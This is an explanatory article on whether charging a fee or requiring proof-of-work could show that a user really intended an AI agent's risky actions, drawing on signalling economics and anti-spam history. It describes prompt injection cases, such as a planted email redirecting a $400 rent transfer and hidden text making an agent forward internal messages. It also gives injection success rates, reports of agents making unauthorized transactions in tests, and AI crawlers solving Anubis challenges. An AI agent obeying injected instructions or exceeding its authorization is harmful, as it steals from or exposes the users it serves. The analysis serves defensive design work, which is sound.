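# Economic cost as a signal of user intent for AI agent actions

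## What the proposal is and what it would have to tell apart

Economic cost as a signal of user intent is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an email account, a web browser, a command shell or a wallet. Some of their actions, like sending money, deleting files or forwarding private messages, are hard to undo. Under the proposal, an action of that kind goes ahead only after somebody gives something up for it, perhaps a small payment, some computing time or a minute of attention. The theory is that a person who really wants the action will accept this, and hardly anyone else will.

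"Anyone else" covers two different problems that a single price would have to catch. Outsiders can plant text in a web page or an email to make the agent act for them, and users can give orders they don't mean.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built or tested exactly this kind of gate for AI agents. Most of the evidence on whether it would work therefore comes from schemes that put a price on email, experiments with prices and friction in other settings, and the behaviour of agents that already hold money.

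### How a stranger's words become a command

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mailbox and spend from the user's wallet, and it receives an instruction to send $400 to the user's landlord. The instruction may come from the user, who wants the rent paid, or from an email that a thief has planted. It may also come from the user but specify the wrong payee by mistake. In each case, the wallet receives a request to move $400.

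The way the assistant works gives the thief a chance to influence it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of six steps. The model receives instructions from the developer who built the agent and from the user. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason about a plan. Then it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details needed to run it. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the loop begins again. To pay the rent, the assistant might search the mailbox for the landlord's account number in one pass and make the transfer in the next.

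Between those two passes the assistant has read email, which anybody can send. Suppose one message claims that the landlord has changed banks and that $400 must go to a new account today. If the model treats that message as its user's wishes, it has obeyed an injected command, which is an instruction that a third party planted in content the agent reads. Security researchers call the attack prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar example, in which a user asks for a summary of an inbox and hidden text in one email gets the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Each extra attempt costs the attacker almost nothing, which matters for any scheme built on price.

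The model can't simply check where an instruction came from. Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels, but Wang and colleagues explain that an agent keeps the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the mailbox in a single context memory. Text markers show where each part ends, but the model still processes everything as one sequence, and an email can imitate the style of a trusted instruction.

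Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something like a surname, and the database runs them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this was solved by changing how queries are built, not by getting better at detecting malicious ones. The programmer fixes the form of the query first and adds the user's input afterwards, so the database can't read the input as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that distinguishes code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the boundary between instructions and data has to sit outside the model, and that injection in an agent with tools is a problem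 of authorization. On that view, whether the agent should make the transfer depends on whether someone entitled to order it has done so, not on how suspicious the email's wording is.

A cost gate would be one of these outside defenses, which is a good part of its appeal. It would only have to check that someone had paid, without reading the email or judging the model's reasoning.

A flat rule that the agent should ignore instructions in its mail won't work either. If the user says "pay the landlord whatever this month's invoice says", the amount should come from an email. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. They found that many defences look effective on existing tests because they suppress the material the agent reads, which doesn't help when the task depends on that material.

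How often injections succeed in 2026 varies widely with the model and the attacker. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and has turned 1,804 of the submitted attacks into a benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the results of one competition. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's failure rate on the benchmark is 0.1% when the attacker has one attempt and 1.0% when the attacker has fifteen. Most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison fell between 24% and 53%. On a version with 1,810 attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fifteen-attempt rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

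Those attacks are fixed in advance, and a persistent attacker does better. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on the same coding scenarios used to test it. Its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 56.87% of the time without injection filters and 12.80% with them. Every success in the unfiltered test came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety classifier diverts a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic considers the test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, but attacks through the fallback still matter because it is part of the product people use. Another gate seems most needed for weaker models and for indirect routes like this fallback, and it will be needed less if the best figures become typical.

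### Three questions inside "intent"

Even a model that no outsider could fool would still carry out its user's mistakes. Asking whether the user intended an action combines three questions: whether the user issued the command, understood the act, and wants it. In daily life the answers usually agree, so one signature can be taken as a yes to all three, but in the $400 case the answers differ.

The planted email fails on the first, since the user never ordered a payment to the thief's account. The case is awkward because the user does want the rent paid, so the forged transfer looks very much like one the user would welcome.

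Now suppose the user's contacts include two people called Novak, a landlord and a plumber, and the user picks the plumber, thinking the money is going to the landlord. No third party is involved and the user did issue the command, but the second answer is no because the user is wrong about who will be paid. The same goes for a user who writes "get the $400 ready for Novak" and finds that the assistant has sent it. These are mistaken commands, in which the instruction came from the user but either doesn't match what the user wants or was misread by the agent.

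A mistaken command can also pass the second question and fail only the third, when the user understood the act on ordering it but doesn't want it. For example, the user chooses the right Novak and the right amount and knows what will happen, but has forgotten paying the same rent on Monday. Or a standing order keeps paying for a flat that the tenant has left.

The first two questions overlap somewhat. Security systems for agents usually trust anything in the user's turn. Narisetty and colleagues repeat a warning from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, that this trust is misplaced when someone has tricked the user into pasting untrusted text. If a fake letter asks the tenant to copy a long "payment reference" that contains an order into the assistant, the user has, in a sense, issued an order without seeing it.

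OpenAI has some measurements of how often the agent, rather than the user, makes these mistakes. It placed its models in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools, and set tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so the rates in ordinary use are presumably lower. The rates also don't measure how often users themselves pick the wrong Novak, which a better model won't necessarily notice.

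### What somebody could give up

The obvious costly act is a payment, which could be a fee or a deposit. The payer never gets a fee back, but a deposit is returned unless someone later judges the action illegitimate (the literature on email calls this a bond). The gate could instead require computation, usually proof-of-work, a calculation that takes a lot of computing to perform but little to check. Other options are a wait or human effort, such as typing the payee's full name and the last digits of the account.

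For the rent, that might mean a $2 fee, a $40 deposit, thirty seconds of intensive computation, a delay until tomorrow morning, or a few lines of careful typing. These use up different people's resources. The money comes from whichever wallet the gate charges, and the computation uses whichever machine runs the agent. A day's delay might be harmless to a thief with a thousand other emails in circulation but quite unpleasant for a tenant whose rent is due tonight. An agent that can operate a computer can also type a payee's name into a box, so even the typing doesn't necessarily need a human.

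### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for a cost gate needs four premises.

1. The party behind the command bears the cost.
2. The cost separates genuine users from attackers.
3. Whoever pays has understood this particular act.
4. Legitimate use survives the price.

If all four hold, the user very probably ordered and understood any action that someone has paid for, and the agent can go ahead. Payment is weaker evidence that the user *wants* the action, because that inference assumes people don't pay for things they understand but don't want. For example, the tenant who has forgotten Monday's payment would pay the $2 without hesitating.

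The scheme also relies on different premises for the two kinds of bad command. Against an injected command, it relies mostly on the first two. Against a mistaken command, the first premise is automatically true, because the user is behind the command and also pays, and the second is irrelevant, because there is no attacker. The scheme then depends entirely on the third. A reader could therefore consistently accept it as a defence against injected commands and reject it as a defence against mistaken ones, or the other way round.

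The first premise can fail if the agent has its own access to a wallet. If the planted email gets the assistant to make the transfer, it can presumably get the assistant to pay the $2 as well, and the tenant then loses $402. The second premise requires a price that genuine users find worth paying and attackers do not, which is hard to set when the thief stands to gain the whole $400.

For the third premise there is a useful formal result about approvals, which raise the same difficulty as payments. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models an assistant whose user, Alice, must approve each message before it goes out. In one version her approval unlocks the sending tool for one use, whatever the content. An injected instruction that acts after Alice approves her reply and before the assistant sends it can use that approval to send her private data instead. The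 software then refuses her real reply, because the approval is spent. In the other version Alice approves the exact text, and the injected message gets through only if it happens to be identical to hers. (Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the two matched.)

Dongol covers information leaks but not attacks in which the agent does something it shouldn't without leaking information, so applying this to a wallet is an analogy, though it seems a close one. If a $2 fee buys "one transfer", a planted instruction can use it before the user's own transfer goes through. Tying the fee to a transfer of $400 to one stated account prevents this. Even then, the fee guarantees only that the transfer made is the one someone paid for. The payer may not have checked the account number, and a user who picked the wrong Novak will still pay for the wrong transfer.

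The fourth premise is there because perfect safety is easy to achieve if nobody needs the agent to work. A monitor that refuses every action passes Dongol's security test trivially, so task completion needs a separate check. Wang and colleagues tested eight existing defences and found none that was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Some that acted at the moment of execution already took up to three times the baseline cost, and charging for each action would add to that. Among genuine users, a tenant who pays rent once a month may not notice $2, but a bookkeeper whose agent pays 300 invoices a month would notice $600.

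### The nearest things in use

Shipped products mostly ask the user for approval or block the action. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, for instance before a purchase. In the workplace tests described above, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Confirming takes a little effort, so in a sense the user already gives something up to approve an action, but that effort is a by-product, and the agent relies on the user's answer. Confirmation also depends on the model recognizing that it should stop.

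Anthropic adds a check that doesn't involve the user. Its "auto mode" scans incoming material for injected instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. In browser tests with 110 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Signed mandates, which record what a user has allowed an agent to buy, rely on permission too. None of these arrangements requires anyone to give something up to show that they mean a command. A price would have to catch commands that a question to the user or a free filter lets through.

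## When a costly act carries information

Asking the user a question is free, and so is answering it. How much an agent can learn from the answer depends on who might be giving it and what they want. Economists studied this problem with job applicants long before AI agents existed, and their models help show when a free answer is enough and when it must be backed by a costly act.

### Where a free answer is enough

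Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company choosing between two jobs for an applicant called Sally. One job needs high ability and the other suits low ability. Sally knows her ability, but the company doesn't. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would find the hard one stressful, the company can just ask her. She has no reason to lie, because lying would get her the job she dislikes.

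Now suppose the hard job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so her claim gives the company no reason to change its mind.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) covers the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing only its own part. In every equilibrium of the paper's model, the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. The following example uses equations from *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she wants the company to overrate her by 0.1. She can then convey at most whether her ability is above or below 0.3. The company's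 best estimate is 0.15 if she says "below" and 0.65 if she says "above". If her ability were exactly 0.3, she would want an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she prefers to say "above" only if her ability is higher than 0.3. If she wanted to be overrated by 0.25 or more, her word would convey nothing.

The tenant from the $400 example is like the first Sally. When the assistant asks which Novak to pay, the tenant wants the right one paid and gains nothing by misleading it, so a free answer is informative if the tenant reads the question. The thief is like the second Sally and wants the transfer to go through whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that if a speaker always wants the same decision, no equilibrium is informative. So if planted text can answer the assistant's question, the answer is no evidence of what the tenant wants.

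A thief can't send a confirmation from a phone they can't reach, so economists treat that confirmation as verifiable information and not as talk. A price is meant to make the required response not worth giving when the thief *could* give it.

### Schooling as a signal

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what could replace an applicant's word when the applicant has little incentive to be truthful. In his main example, an employer faces two groups that look alike, but each person in one is worth 1 to the employer and each person in the other is worth 2. Schooling makes nobody more productive in this example, but a quantity *y* of it costs the less productive group *y* and the other group only *y*/2. Spence counts time and mental strain as costs along with money.

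Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without it. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and is better off. Only the more productive applicants get the schooling, so the employer's belief about schooling is correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1, the less productive would get the schooling too, and above 2, neither group would.

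Separation, where more and less productive people choose different levels of a signal, depends on Spence's "critical assumption" that the signal costs the more productive less. Otherwise, everyone would respond to the pay scale in the same way. But this cost difference isn't sufficient. If schooling came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit could be too little to deter the less productive and three too much to be worthwhile for the more productive. No threshold would then separate the two groups, even though schooling would still cost the more productive less.

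A costly requirement can also persist without separating the groups. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling is less productive and that everyone else is average. An average applicant is worth 1.5, so less productive applicants who get the schooling keep 1.1, more than the 1 they would get without it. Everyone therefore goes to school, and the employer learns nothing from it. Because no one applies without schooling, the employer never sees evidence against the assumption, and the requirement can last indefinitely. Similarly, a $2 charge that every user and every thief routinely pays would not distinguish between them.

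Even when the sorting works, the more productive applicants bear its cost. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs them more without changing its accuracy. With groups of equal size, these applicants would have been better off with no signalling, when everyone earned 1.5. The designer of a cost gate would therefore want the lowest fee that keeps attackers out, because any amount above that comes entirely from genuine users.

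Spence limited the model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. For them, the cost of a signal, rather than their reputation, makes it believable. The model fits the sender of a planted email very well, but it fits the tenant less well because the tenant may have paid the same landlord through the same assistant for two years.

In Spence's market the applicants, who have the information, take the costly action. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) distinguishes this from screening, where the poorly informed side offers a menu of contracts and learns from what people choose. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses the standard example, insurance. Customers who expect few accidents will accept less cover for a lower premium, while those who expect many prefer to pay for full cover.

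A cost gate is a form of screening, since its operator sets the fee before any command arrives. Users don't have to guess how much to spend to be convincing, but legitimate users and thieves still have to respond differently to the offer. A menu of options can easily sort people by the wrong trait. For example, a gate that offered an immediate transfer for $2 or a free one tomorrow would separate people in a hurry from people who can wait, and a thief could be in either group.

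### Handicaps, and what a cheat would lose

Biologists reached a similar idea when explaining why peahens prefer males with long tails, which seem bad for survival. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that females prefer these tails because they are a handicap that tests the male. A female who chooses a male with a large tail gets a mate who has passed the test.

The proposal met a lot of resistance until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, gave it a mathematical form. In the model, females can't observe a male's quality, so they estimate it from how much he advertises. Natural selection shapes how much males of each quality advertise. Advertising lowers a male's fitness, and a higher estimate raises it. For the signal to work, a small increase in advertising must lower fitness less for a better male, relative to what he gains from a higher estimate. Grafen showed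 that a stable and honest equilibrium exists under these conditions, and that advertising must affect fitness in this way in any such equilibrium. One possible application is an antelope that leaps high while fleeing a lion. The leaps slow its escape, which is presumably more dangerous for a weak antelope than for a strong one. Grafen offers this as a coherent explanation and doesn't claim to have established it.

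He went further and concluded that persuasive signalling requires waste. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, think this is a mistake that an entire field adopted. In their view, a signal is kept honest by how much a cheat would lose by sending it, not by the expense to honest signallers, which may be zero. They cite a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist in which animals competing for food can give one of two calls that take no effort, one for "strong" and one for "weak". A weak animal that calls "strong" risks a fight with a truly strong one. If that risk outweighs the food it might win by bluffing, the calls are honest. Penn and Számadó also argue that the cost to honest males in Grafen's equilibrium comes from a separate assumption about the worst males, not from his equations.

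Grafen's 1990 discussion of Enquist's model can serve as a defence. He agreed that the calls have no necessary cost, but pointed out that they become costly once other animals respond, and that claiming strength costs a weak animal more than a strong one. On that reading, part of the dispute is about what to call a cost. The dispute has also continued over which signals count as handicaps. Penn and Számadó reject a later proposal by Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry to include some signals that physical limits make hard to fake.

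The critics' point seems more useful for a cost gate. Charging honest users isn't valuable in itself, so a scheme that cost them nothing would be better if cheats still expected to lose money. Refundable deposits try to do this, and they change the calculation below.

Penn and Számadó also point out that signalling can be honest even if the signal doesn't cost cheats more, provided honest signallers gain more from being believed. Grafen's formal condition allows this because it compares cost with advantage, although he mentions only differences in cost in his verbal summary. A flat $2 fee is the same for everyone, unlike schooling in Spence's model, which is harder for less productive people. The fee can therefore separate tenants from thieves only if the tenant gains more from the transfer going through than the thief does.

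### The fee that would have to exist

Call the fee *F*. Consider a thief whose planted command has got as far as the gate. If *G* is the amount at stake and *p* is the chance of ending up with it, the command is worth *p* × *G* to the thief on average, and paying makes sense if the fee is lower than that. The user will pay if the fee is lower than *B*, the benefit of having the agent do the job instead of getting it done some other way. A fee that separates them must therefore satisfy

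*p* × *G* < *F* < *B*.

This assumes that both sides weigh costs against gains sensibly and that each pays from their own pocket. (For a thief who can spend the user's money, the left-hand side is no obstacle.)

*B* is easy to overestimate. Paying the rent matters a great deal to a tenant who could otherwise be evicted, but the tenant can also pay by hand in the bank's app, so a tenant who turns down the fee loses only a few minutes. Suppose the agent's help is worth $5, and the thief has an even chance of getting the $400 because the bank may stop the transfer. The thief then expects $200, so no fee can be high enough to deter the thief and low enough for the tenant to accept.

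No fee can deter the thief without also deterring this tenant. Both would pay a $2 fee. At $10, the tenant would pay the rent by hand instead, but the thief would still pay any fee up to $200. With the other figures unchanged, a fee could deter only the thief if the thief's chance of success were below 1.25%.

The result differs for actions worth little to a stranger. The figures in this table are also assumptions, chosen only to show the pattern.

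| Action | Attacker's expected gain | User's benefit from using the agent | Fees that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $400 to any account | $200 | $5 | None |
| Forward a month of work email to an outside address | $50 | $1 | None |
| Send one message to a contact | 1 cent | 25 cents | Between 1 and 25 cents |
| Order groceries to the user's own home | About zero | $4 | Anything under $4 |

When an action hands over something that anyone could use, such as money or secrets, there is usually no cost that a user would accept but an attacker would not, because the attacker gains the full value while the user gains only convenience. Such a cost usually exists for small acts that an attacker needs to repeat thousands of times, and for acts whose results stay with the user. The first group includes most of the actions that people would want to protect by imposing a cost.

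The rows also vary with the attack and the attacker. An advertisement sent from a friend's account may earn a cent, but a convincing plea for emergency cash from the same account could earn hundreds of dollars. Some attackers aren't after money. A stranger gains little from deleting somebody's files, but a business rival or a bitter former partner might pay $50 to do it.

*B* can be much larger when the job can't practically be done by hand. Suppose a trading firm can place a $400 order in time only through its agent, and the order would bring in a profit of $250. If a thief could again expect $200 from hijacking the agent, a $201 fee would separate the firm from the thief, because only the firm would still gain after paying it. But the firm would keep only $49 of its profit on each genuine order, and few firms would want to keep using the agent on those terms.

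Where the gate charges also matters. If it charges at the transfer, the thief pays only after the injection has worked, so failed attempts are free. The gate could instead charge for each incoming email. If each email had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hijacking the agent, as in Anthropic's single-attempt test of Fable 5.1, and the thief had the same even chance of keeping the money, each email would be worth only 20 cents to the thief. But the landlord and everyone else who writes to the tenant would also have to pay, so the charge could not exceed what sending an email is worth to them.

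Grafen explains that bright colours can warn predators that an animal tastes nasty, but only if being conspicuous happens to harm nasty species less than edible ones. If it happens to harm them more, warning colours don't evolve. Likewise, nothing guarantees that honest users will gain more from an action than attackers do, and in the rent example they gain far less.

### What a payment does to the odds

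Real users and attackers vary, so a fee will rarely separate them completely. The same argument can be put in terms of probability, as Spence does for hiring, where an employer starts with a prior belief about applicants and revises it after seeing their schooling.

For a gate, the prior is the proportion of commands that are genuine before anyone is asked to pay. The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone pays when the command is genuine, divided by the probability that someone pays when it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds that a command is genuine, given that someone has paid for it.

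An agent might receive 10,000 requests to send a message, of which 9,900 are genuine and 100 come from planted text, so the prior odds that a request is genuine are 99 to 1. If the gate charges 5 cents per message, and 90% of genuine users pay but only 1% of attackers do, the likelihood ratio is 90 and the posterior odds for a paid request are 8,910 to 1. The gate lets through 8,910 genuine messages and one planted one. It stops 99 attacks, but also 990 genuine messages that their senders did not think were worth 5 cents.

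The one attacker who still pays is consistent with the theory. Grafen expects some cheating in any stable signalling system, but it must be rare enough that the signal stays honest on average. He writes that cheats "impose a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal". If many more attackers found a use for 5-cent messages, the ratio would fall and a payment would be weaker evidence.

Someone has to notice such a change. In Spence's model, the employer learns how productive people are after hiring them and adjusts the pay scale for the next group. The operator of a gate would have to learn from thefts that victims discover and report, which could take weeks if the false payee looks like a landlord.

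The ratio must also be calculated separately for mistaken commands. A tenant who has picked the wrong Novak is as likely to pay as one who has picked the right one, so the ratio is one and the payment does not change the odds of a mistake.

For rent transfers, a higher fee can make a paid request less likely to be genuine. Suppose the same 100 planted requests are among 10,000 transfer requests. A $2 fee that everyone pays leaves the odds that a request is genuine at 99 to 1. Suppose that at $10 only a fifth of the tenants value the agent's help enough to keep paying, while all the thieves pay because each expects $200. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, and the posterior odds fall to about 20 to 1. Planted requests go from 1% of all requests to 4.8% of paid ones. The fee blocks 7,920 genuine requests and no thefts. At $150, presumably no tenant would pay, so every payment would come from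 a thief.

At some prices, payment would even be a reason for the operator to refuse. Suppose tenants value the agent's help at $5 on average and a planted transfer costs $200 on average. With no fee, the operator should allow a transfer if the odds that it is genuine are better than 40 to 1, and they are 99 to 1. With a $10 fee, the tenants who still pay are the ones who value the help most. If it is worth $12 to them, the odds need to be better than about 17 to 1, and they are about 20 to 1, so the decision is close. If the fee is $20 and only one tenant in fifty still pays, for help worth $25, the odds need to be better than 8 to 1. They have fallen to about 2 to 1, so the operator should refuse.

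## Computation as the price: proof-of-work against spam and crawlers

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a sender's computer solve a small computational problem before sending each email. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, describe the solved problem as evidence that the sender believes the email is worth receiving. Five seconds of computing per message would hardly bother someone writing to a friend, but a spammer with one computer would need 58 days to send a million messages.

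This is nearly the argument for a cost gate, with computation in place of money. Critics quantified the argument in 2004, and website operators have been using a version of this approach against AI crawlers since 2025.

### How the puzzle works

Dwork and Naor's version of proof-of-work required the sender to compute a moderately hard function of the message, and it relied on a central authority with a secret key. Adam Back independently invented hashcash, which needs no central authority and became the best-known version.

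Hashcash uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. Changing one character gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows how to work backwards from a number to a text that produces it. The sender's computer writes a short string containing the recipient's address, the time and a counter, and hashes it. If the result starts with enough zeros in binary, the computer has solved the puzzle. Otherwise it changes the counter and tries again.

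Each binary digit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a hash starts with *k* zeros with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and finding such a hash takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> tries. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and each additional zero doubles the work. The recipient only has to hash the finished string once and count the leading zeros.

Including the recipient's address and the time in the puzzle prevents reuse of the solution. Without the address, a spammer could solve one puzzle and attach the solution to a million emails. The time lets the recipient reject old solutions and keep a list of recent ones to catch duplicates. Tying a $2 fee to a single transfer to a stated account prevents reuse in the same way. However, a solution shows only which message the computer worked for, not whether a person had read it, and the fee has the same limit.

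The same puzzle also takes longer on a slower computer. Laurie and Clayton note that ten seconds of work on a fast desktop computer of the time could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. To narrow the gap, Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed puzzles that depend on fetching data from memory, because memory speeds vary much less between machines than processor speeds do. Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg then developed puzzles of this kind that took only four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest.

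### How much work would stop spam

Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be if every email carried one. They estimated that in mid-2004 the world sent about 47 billion spam emails and 25 billion legitimate ones a day. Excluding mailing lists, which would need an exemption, the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day. A workable puzzle had to allow those 60 while limiting spammers to too few emails to be worth sending. Headroom is the factor between the volume legitimate users need and the volume the scheme must deny to attackers.

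One way to set a puzzle's difficulty is to make it hard enough that spam is unprofitable. A $500 computer that lasted a thousand days cost 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection brought that to about a dollar. A spammer who ran 100 of these machines and wanted a profit of $100 a day therefore needed $2 a day from each. Spammers charged about 0.005 cents per email but had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought puzzles could drive the price back up. At 0.1 cents, 2,000 emails bring in $2. Limiting a machine to 2,000 emails a day requires a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds per email (86,400 seconds divided by 2,000).

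The higher price was plausible because some products advertised through spam had large profit margins. About three spam emails in 100,000 led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents per email the advertiser would pay around $33 per sale. Sellers of fake medicine could easily afford this, since they charged $59.95 for something that cost them $2.50 to make.

The limit of 2,000 emails per machine is 33 times the 60 that an average user sends. But spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had, and even memory-based puzzles leave a fourfold difference in speed. Laurie and Clayton therefore divided by four, which reduces the headroom to about 8 times the average user's volume. Even this may be optimistic, because a spammer sending 2,000 emails per machine still covers the running costs, and anyone content with less than $100 a day would keep spamming.

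The other calculation assumes that spammers steal their computing. Viruses already let them take over other people's machines, and Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of one million hijacked machines. (Estimates of how many computers the MyDoom virus alone had infected that January ranged from half a million to three million.) Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails per day, which takes a puzzle of 346 seconds. The headroom is then about 4. The owners of the hijacked machines supply the computing, much as a tenant would pay the fee if a thief could spend from the tenant's wallet.

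At 346 seconds each, the average computer's 60 daily emails would take almost six hours of computing. Laurie and Clayton also considered a target of one spam email per thousand legitimate ones, which would require nearly an hour of computing per message. The 60 emails would then take more than a day.

These figures are for an average user, but users vary. Laurie and Clayton used a day of records from a large British internet provider, covering about 50,000 customers. Most sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more, and some would have exceeded the limits.

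| | Making spam unprofitable | Limiting a million hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle per email | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Emails per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Headroom | 8 | 4 |
| Customers over the limit, by daily volume | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit, by hourly volume | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because spammers' machines run all day, while many people switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail.

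Most of the inputs were rough, and the first version of the paper contained an arithmetic error that Laurie and Clayton later corrected. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because the two wanted headroom of many orders of magnitude and found less than one. Faster computers don't increase the headroom, because if every machine becomes ten times as fast, the puzzle has to become ten times as hard.

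Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof-of-work only for a first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied on a cryptography mailing list that the aim had been to test pure proof-of-work, which the figures showed "cannot be a complete solution in itself". Exempting known correspondents might change the result, but it would add many complications.

### Charging strangers more

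In 2006, Debin Liu and Jean Camp of Indiana University designed a proof-of-work scheme in which the puzzle's difficulty depends on the sender's reputation. In the version that Liu (2007) describes in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, an unknown sender faces a hard puzzle. The puzzle becomes much easier after several emails without spam, but a single detected spam email makes it hard again for a while. Giving unknown senders hard puzzles made sense at the time because more than 95% of the email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious.

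Liu simulated the scheme with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. The average puzzle took about 52 seconds for legitimate mail and 349 seconds for spam, which is roughly the time that Laurie and Clayton required for hijacked machines.

It's not clear how much of this improvement comes from proof-of-work. If a mail provider used the same filter without puzzles and deleted whatever it flagged, 470 million of Laurie and Clayton's 47 billion daily spam emails would get through, or about 1.9% of the volume of legitimate mail. The filter alone would therefore achieve most of the reduction needed to reach the 1% target, although its assumed accuracy is at the top of the 92% to 99% range that vendors claimed. The puzzle mainly makes the filter's mistakes less harmful, because a legitimate sender who is flagged loses some minutes of computing time instead of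 the message.

Liu also describes a variant in which known senders skip the puzzle and strangers solve one that takes more than 400 seconds. This variant relies almost entirely on the list of known senders to sort senders.

Spammers could also use somebody else's reputation. A commentary on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, argued that they would find out which hijacked machines had a good reputation and send from those, just as they already switched machines when one was blacklisted. Its author added that Dwork had agreed in conversation that hijacked machines made proof-of-work unusable. One reader answered that a home computer never sends enough mail to earn a good reputation, and that the big senders that do can afford to protect their machines. That reply is fair for email but doesn't apply to AI agents, because a planted instruction acts through the user's own assistant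 and so has whatever reputation the user has built up.

### Anubis and the crawlers

Hashcash never became common for email, but a similar scheme is now widely used on the web. Anubis is a program by Xe Iaso that operators place in front of a website to keep out AI crawlers, which copy pages in bulk and can overload a small server. A new visitor's browser has to find a number that, combined with text from the site, gives a hash with enough leading zeros. The visitor then has access for a week.

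In *Anubis*, Ormandy (2025) estimated how much computation this requires of a crawler. The default setting requires 16 zero bits, which takes about 65,536 tries. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of protected sites. A week's access to all of them would take about 754 million hashes. A virtual machine from Google's free tier computed around two million hashes a second, so it could compute them all in about six minutes.

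A crawler that spreads its requests over many addresses might not be able to reuse one solution for a week, but the work still takes little computing power. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the Linux project's site kernel.org, has estimated that bots make about seven million requests a day to the site. If each request needed its own solution at Anubis's difficulty 5 (20 zero bits), about 40 machines like Ormandy's could keep up by running around the clock.

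Human visitors spend more time on the same puzzle than automated programs do. Ormandy solved one in 17 milliseconds with a short program, while users with limited devices posted many complaints on the Anubis forums. One visitor to kernel.org reported that a laptop had once taken more than three minutes.

Anubis nevertheless helped for a time. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, put Anubis in front of its code server, and Slashdot reported in March 2025 that only about 3.2% of requests got through. That November, Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, described "quite some success" with Anubis on another server, but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used Anubis.

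In a post that moelf (2025) shared on the forum Hacker News, the code-hosting site Codeberg wrote that AI crawlers seemed to have already learned to solve proof-of-work challenges. Fixing a faulty block on the crawlers' network addresses, rather than making the challenges harder, reportedly ended that wave of crawling.

At kernel.org, Ryabitsev, who posts as Ryabitsev-Prime, found that bots were solving proof-of-work puzzles at difficulty 5 and that difficulty 6 made the site usable only for "extremely patient people". Each level is sixteen times as hard as the one before, so the operator had no intermediate setting that might stop bots without making most people wait too long.

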